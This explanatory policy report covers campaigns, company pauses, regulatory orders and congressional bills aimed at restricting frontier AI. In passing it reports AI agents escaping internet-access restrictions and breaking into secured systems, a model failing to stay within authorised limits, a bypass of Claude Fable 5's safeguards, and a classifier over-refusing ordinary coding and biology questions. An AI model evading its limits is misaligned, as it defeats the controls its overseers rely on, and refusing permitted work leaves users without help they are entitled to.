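Irreplaceable, an advocacy group founded in August 2026, wants to stop frontier development altogether. In the first week of December, it began a seven-figure campaign based on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws. The campaign followed a summer and autumn of incidents and began just after Democrats won control of Congress.

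The group had already called for a national walkout on October 20. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Public Citizen. In November the group joined Public Citizen and two other groups in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the plaintiffs asked a California court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models, on the grounds that dangerous AI is a public nuisance. Unlike the earlier calls, a court order would bind the companies without a vote in Congress.

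Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacked the campaign's historical model and quoted the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* questioned whether the movement was spontaneous. It reported that Irreplaceable was paying organisers $2,000 a week, hadn't named its donors and had ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Paid organisers are common in political campaigns, and the nurses' union existed long before this campaign. Still, a list of partners doesn't show how many of their members want a freeze, and anonymous funding makes Protos' doubts harder to dismiss.

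The table applies the four tests for a claimed restriction to the results of all five calls. The first row describes September 2023, and the others describe early December 2026.

| Call | Binding? | In effect? | Followed and hard to avoid? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Superintelligence statement | No, only a bill | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
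| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | No shared way to slow every company | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Amodei's plan | No | Partly, through evaluators at two companies | Partly, because their access is limited | Less than three months old |
| Irreplaceable's freeze | No, only a lawsuit | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### What companies did in place of law

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

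The new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the pledge had lasted less than two and a half years, and no outsider could prevent the change. In his November essay, Amodei again promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. As Zvi objected, Amodei didn't explain how the company would find that out.

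After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported on August 18. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. On September 20, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause that covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

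Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision kept that model from the public but slowed releases only briefly, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out within eight weeks of the report. The new model may have been safer, but outsiders would need results from the same tests on both models to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

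The White House accord of September 29 brought the companies' promises together. Trump signed it with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it had no legal force and did not include a pause.

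| Measure | Who could verify it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Anthropic and anyone it gave access | Anthropic, which did |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI and anyone it gave access | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The public, for its release, but only OpenAI for internal use | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Anthropic and its evaluators, if they had enough access | Anthropic |
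| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators themselves, within the access they get | The company that admits them |
| White House accord | Company auditors and outside auditors | Any company for itself, or the White House for the whole accord |

An outside evaluator can make it more embarrassing for a company to break a promise, which may matter if the company wants to keep the trust of its customers and employees. But neither the evaluator nor the auditors under the accord can order the company to stop.

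### China, incumbents and commercial motives

Opponents of a slowdown most often argue that China would catch up. If the United States leads by L months, pauses for P months and China keeps its pace, the remaining lead is L − P. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a two-year lead, which would allow a pause of almost two years. But nobody knows L very precisely. If it is between 6 and 24 months, a one-year pause could leave the United States anywhere from a year ahead to six months behind. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models, in which case the lead is smaller than a comparison of release dates suggests.

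In 2023, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing the theft of models. This would allow time for a slowdown, but it could also make the third step of his plan harder, because a government that sees the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance has little reason to join. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it that way, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

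A second objection is that rules would protect the companies already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic can afford $200 million a year, but most start-ups couldn't. The magazine also alleges that METR has financial ties to people close to Anthropic's leaders, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

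Advocates of a slowdown can answer the complaint about costs by limiting the rules to frontier models, which few companies can build. Government could also pay for the evaluations, which would make the evaluators more independent. But an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is written for lawyers who advise on such agreements. The legal risk gives even a company that sincerely wants a slowdown a reason to ask the government to require one.

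The third objection concerns money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, ten weeks after Amodei's essay, and Alberto mentions a cynical reading of the essay as marketing for the sale. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that Amodei was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and asks for better evidence this time. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because it happened to a real company, but it doesn't prove Amodei's forecast about the whole internet.

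Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's second essay but didn't trust Anthropic to act on it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things the essay proposed. As a fair test, he suggested writing a strong bill based on Amodei's principles and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support the bill. If Anthropic did, and spent money lobbying for it, the charge that the company was seeking easy publicity would be much weaker.

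Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make nearly the opposite complaint. They think nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so a system of approvals could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the plan fails regardless of Amodei's motives.

### Did the calls fail?

None of the five calls has led to a pause so far. Supporters can argue that a campaign may work first by changing what officials are willing to discuss. The Future of Life Institute made this argument within days of its 2023 letter, when it said that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics. In 2026, Trump signed the accord about two weeks after dismissing guardrails. AP also reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, and Nat Purser, who works for a group that favors mandatory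 audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

Much of this could have happened anyway. Between Amodei's essay and the accord, OpenAI disclosed new incidents and announced another pause. Purser said she was optimistic because of growing public engagement and new state laws. The accord might even have reduced the pressure for legislation by giving officials something to sign that required little of them.

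Timing could help separate the effects of the calls from those of the incidents. Researchers could count how often officials mentioned limits on AI development each week in speeches, hearings and bills. A jump after the Hugging Face disclosure but before Amodei's essay would suggest the incident was the cause. A jump just after the essay would be some evidence that the essay had an effect, especially if officials borrowed its language or their staff named it as a reason. The effect of the employees' letter would be much harder to assess because the letter came only a week after the disclosure.

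The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a cleaner test, since no comparable incident accompanied it. Five months later, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. AP's summary lists its priorities as protecting children, containing electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating people about AI, with no mention of limits on more capable models. This is only one document, from an administration that opposes such limits, but it suggests that the statement, though famous, had little influence on the White House before the break-ins.

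The claim that the calls changed the debate also needs a deadline, or its supporters could make it indefinitely. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable sets itself a deadline of January 1, 2030 for getting binding regulations enacted, after pressing a new president and Congress to act in 2029. If that date passes without a binding limit on frontier development, it will be much harder to argue that changing the debate was enough.

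## Orders that took a model offline, and why they were lifted

No campaign has won a binding pause, but officials have twice forced a leading AI model offline. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks in 2026. The officials' reasons had little to do with the campaigns, and they lifted the orders once the companies had accepted conditions.

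### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an emergency procedure. He used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58 lets a national regulator limit or ban the use of personal data.

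The Garante therefore didn't have to show that ChatGPT was dangerous. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days before the order, a bug had shown some users' chat titles and payment details to other users.

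OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked them on March 31. On April 11, the Garante set out what the company had to do:

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ask users in Italy to confirm their age | On ChatGPT's return |
| Explain publicly how it uses personal data | April 30 |
| Justify training by consent or "legitimate interest", not by its contract with users | April 30 |
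| Let people object to the use of their data and have false data corrected or deleted | April 30 |
| Advertise these rights in the Italian media | May 15 |
| Submit a plan for real age checks | May 31 |

ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI had published the explanation, added an age question and given people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data. It said it couldn't yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete the data instead. None of the conditions limited what the model could do or how powerful the next one could be.

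Public pressure probably played little part in the order. The Future of Life Institute had published its letter calling for a six-month pause just over a week earlier, but the Garante's complaints were about privacy and children. The best-known political reaction came from Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini, who called the block disproportionate.

Many Italians also got around the order, which was binding but easy to avoid. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

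The investigation continued long after the block was lifted. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine for the missing legal basis, the lack of transparency and age checks, and OpenAI's failure to report the data leak to it. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The privacy controls OpenAI introduced to get ChatGPT back are still in place.

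### DeepSeek, the order that didn't go away

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek on January 30, 2025, ten days after the release of R1. It had asked the Chinese companies behind the service what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

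That order apparently still stood in January 2026, when Italy's competition authority accepted separate promises from DeepSeek about warning users of false answers. If so, it had already lasted about twelve times as long as the block on ChatGPT. South Korea's privacy regulator also stopped new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025, but there the company cooperated and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed after about ten weeks.

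The difference between the two countries suggests that an order tends to last if the company won't negotiate. But Italy's order restricts less than it seems to, because it can't stop people from downloading R1 and running it themselves.

### Fable 5: three days on the market, 18 under controls

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend software, as it had done with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates, and the table adds the most important reactions.

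| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 14 | More than 80 security executives and experts ask the government to lift the order |
| June 18 | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House send Commerce 12 questions |
| June 23 | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
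| June 26 | Commerce allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, and requests also reached the model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this difficulty for firms that had built the model into their products. Anthropic therefore cut off Americans too. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

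The security concern was that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past one of the safeguards, and officials learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also gives Anthropic's account, which was that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

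Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the security experts who wrote on June 14 supported its position. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Commerce has published no technical evidence for its view. The public evidence for withdrawing the model is weak, though officials may know more than they can disclose.

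### What law the order used

Early accounts disagreed about the legal basis because neither side had published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) discussed Commerce's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The order, a letter that Bloomberg published on June 16, relied on two other provisions.

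One legal ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk of their reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the same two grounds. The House members named both in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) and asked what facts supported the finding of a military risk.

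Reports also differed on whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given a reason. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited this risk. Both reports can be true, because Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation requires but didn't explain how the models would create it.

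The two provisions probably do not cover ordinary use of a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, while the weights stay on the server. In 2016, the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release.

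The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rules exclude that version. Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

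Commerce's own opinions also weaken the legal case for the order. Mayer Brown points to three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department held that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Danes.

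No court had ruled on these arguments when Commerce lifted the controls. The Next Web (2026) reported that the customer, Legion LegalTech, had asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, but Legion filed only a week before the controls ended. A judge may dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer applies, so a short order can escape review even if it was unlawful. Anthropic complied without waiting for a ruling. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", which gave the company a strong reason to obey the order before contesting it.

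### Who wanted the order, and who got it lifted

There is no sign that public opinion prompted the order. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and the warning came privately from a business partner. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

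Some people suspected the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But officials had considered export controls some weeks before it, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic revoked the access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The security concern was therefore older than the Amazon report, and both motives may have played a part.

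Almost all the visible pressure was to lift the order or explain it. CyberScoop (2026) found scepticism and caution in Congress, and the House members asked to know by June 26 which criteria Commerce would use to restore access. Commerce exempted approved organisations from the controls on Mythos 5 that same day, though this might be a coincidence. Lutnick gave a different reason in the exemption letter, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026), and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

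Lutnick's letter of June 30 gives the official explanation for lifting the controls. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases.
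- It will give officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards.
- It will share information about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government research.

Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, but the classifier was a real change. It blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sends them to an older model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users complained in the first days after Fable 5's return that coding was more restricted and that the model refused to answer basic biology questions.

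Lutnick also kept the right to impose the license requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Relations did improve, and Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that in September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "they've done what we asked".

Anthropic had argued from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that withdrawing every model with a flaw this narrow would stop nearly all frontier model releases. That is probably right if, as Anthropic believes, nobody can yet build safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them.

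### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 on request

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The government had asked for this after seeing what the new models could do. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes Sam Altman's complaint that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI described the arrangement as short-term and released the model more widely in July.

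*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated", but OpenAI described a request, and no order like the one to Anthropic has become public. OpenAI still had good reason to agree, because Anthropic's models were under export controls at the time. Kessler made the implied threat fairly explicit in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

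The request is some evidence that the administration wasn't concerned only with Anthropic. The treatment was still unequal, since OpenAI could plan a limited launch while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

### Why one signature is enough

Commerce could act within hours because it used an "is informed" letter, a way to tell one company privately that a license requirement now applies. Before issuing a general export rule, it usually publishes a proposal and invites comments, which can take months. Kessler said "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications do.

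Commerce can withdraw the requirement just as easily, with a second letter. After a legislature passes a restriction, its sponsors and the groups that campaigned for it usually object to a repeal. An official who acts alone has no such coalition. Nobody had campaigned for the Fable order, so almost nobody defended it, and it immediately hurt customers and a company with plenty of lawyers and access to officials.

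A similar case is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have put the weights of some advanced models under export control. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a much broader control on two models by letter.

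### From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14409

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies that trained models above a set computing threshold to report their plans and the results of their safety tests. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

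The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. It had lasted 448 days. Trump didn't need new evidence about AI or a vote in Congress to revoke it. He used a single document to revoke 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including this one.

Some of the work continued under other names. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later, according to Anthropic, the center tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The White House budget office also replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but kept a chief AI officer in each major agency and extra checks for high-impact uses. The reporting duty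 on companies ended, and it was the only part that resembled a restriction on frontier development.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is weaker on paper. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to design a classified test of which models are covered. According to Spencer Fane, the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

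Ten days later, Commerce required Anthropic to get a license. This was consistent with the new order because Commerce was relying on export law. A company can therefore decline the voluntary arrangement without breaking any rule and still receive an "is informed" letter after its release. The order leaves more room for restriction than its wording suggests, but only if officials are willing to use export law.

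### How long executive orders usually last

The most relevant quantitative study is Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), which covers executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. This method can include orders still in force, even though their full lifespan is unknown. She found that an order's survival depends both on the politics when a president signs it and on what happens later. Presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with ideologically.

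An average survival rate for all executive orders would be a poor guide to how long AI orders last, because many orders are routine. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 80 of 100 orders reorganise committees or fill gaps in procedure, and 95% of these last ten years. The other 20 are politically contested, and 30% of them last ten years. Then 82 of the 100 survive, but applying that 82% to a contested order would overstate its chance of lasting ten years almost threefold.

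Executive Order 14110 was clearly in the contested group, and it was revoked at the first change of party. This fits Thrower's finding, though one case can't confirm it. Executive Order 14409 may have a better chance under a Democratic successor, since Democrats have mostly wanted more oversight of AI, and companies have little reason to fight an arrangement they can decline. Trump could also revoke the order at any time. Only Congress could turn the arrangement into a duty that the next president couldn't revoke alone.

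## Why restriction bills stall in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several such duties in 2026, as well as a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. None had become law by December 4, when AP reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the core ideas of a final bill.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligent AI on September 3, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. His office cited the recent break-ins by AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, though the timing makes the ban look like a response to the release. In March, before either event, Sanders had also introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safety laws.

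### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI.

The Standard reported that the pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would apply even to new models of that scale. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Models already on the market could stay there, but a developer couldn't retrain one to remove a dangerous flaw unless Congress allowed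 an exception.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Republican senators blocked a vote on its first director until July 2013. But a president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with people who would write lenient rules.

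The bill would replace the temporary pause with permanent licensing. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also need federal approval before deploying a system, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Under the first wording, a prosecutor might have argued that Astra was already illegal, because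 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The second wording would make that argument much harder. Both versions also cover any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Crowell & Moring lists different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These are probably the dangerous capabilities that the bill would restrict separately, since Casar said it would also halt abilities such as AI developing new AI. If so, this part of the bill could affect existing models even though nobody has built a superintelligence, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems.

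Individuals who recklessly violate certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison term applies to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside a company. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could forfeit assets or be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

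### Bills that would test, audit or switch off

Most of the other proposals would let development continue.

| Bill | Sponsors | Ordinary duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Pause, then charters and approvals | Yes, for every covered model at the start |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Take part in federal testing | A developer that refuses testing can't deploy |
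| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Keep a working way to shut systems down | Homeland Security, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The Energy Department would have 90 days to create the testing program. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. That minimum is $365 million a year, less than twice what Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay Accenture for evaluations. A rich company might treat the penalty as a business expense unless a court imposed much more.

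Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned another bill to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Such a mechanism would restrict AI only once someone used it.

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about audits and reports, but its emergency power is stronger than the one behind the order against Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, so Commerce wouldn't have to argue that answering a question online is an export. But the test for using the power is stricter, and a narrow way around one safeguard, as Anthropic described the problem with Fable 5, probably wouldn't count as an imminent catastrophic risk.

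### Stuck in committee

Congress numbers most bills in order of introduction, so the numbers H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 mean that members had introduced about 16,000 bills since January 2025. The previous Congress enacted 274 laws in two years. If this one enacts a similar number, fewer than 2% of bills will become law under their own names, though others will pass as parts of larger bills.

A committee chair can block a bill by not scheduling it. The Senate sent the Sanders bill to the Commerce Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been since September 29, 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no further action on that bill as of June 2026. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a different AI bill, led by the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Cruz said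 the question was whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the negotiations and opposed a light-touch approach.

The Democratic victory in November didn't settle who should handle AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee, which could bring the proposals together, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the Senate leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the idea.

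### No time on the floor

A bill that leaves committee still needs time for debate and a vote, and party leaders control that time. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any proposal to be ready for a vote before the elections. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the AI bills, but the House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after Election Day.

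The House recess came at a bad time for supporters of restriction. Altman and Amodei had just called for slower development, and a bipartisan group of lawmakers was ready to act. By the time members returned, the press had new stories to cover, including the election results and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told AP that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also argues that the parties are most likely to cooperate during crises. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

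These examples don't show how often a crisis leads to a law, because they include only crises that did. School shootings seldom lead to one, and the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody, hasn't led to one. It would probably take a much more harmful incident to make a president of either party want a law within weeks.

### Counting votes for 2027

Every bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators, counting the independents who caucus with them. According to Lau and colleagues, they had won at least 259 of 435 House seats by December 1, with three seats not yet in the totals.

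The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

| Step | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would be 28 votes short of an override instead of 31. Absences could also lower the number of votes needed, because an override takes two-thirds of those voting. For each Democrat who votes against a bill, one more Republican must support it. If six Democratic senators opposed the Sanders ban, for example, it would need 10 Republicans to reach a final vote and 17 to override a veto.

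For a bill that Trump would sign, the hardest step is getting the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. A bill he would veto needs a two-thirds vote to override him, and persuading a quarter of the Senate's Republicans to defy him is much harder than persuading four to end debate. Senate Democrats could change the rules so that a simple majority can end debate on a bill, but they can't change the two-thirds requirement, which is in the Constitution.

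Sponsors sometimes attach a restriction to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. In December 2020, Trump vetoed that year's defense bill partly because it left internet companies' legal protections in place. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and the protections stayed. A new AI restriction could soon pass as part of the 2027 defense bill, because House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to it. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But that would restrict a rival's AI development, which is politically far easier than restricting American companies.

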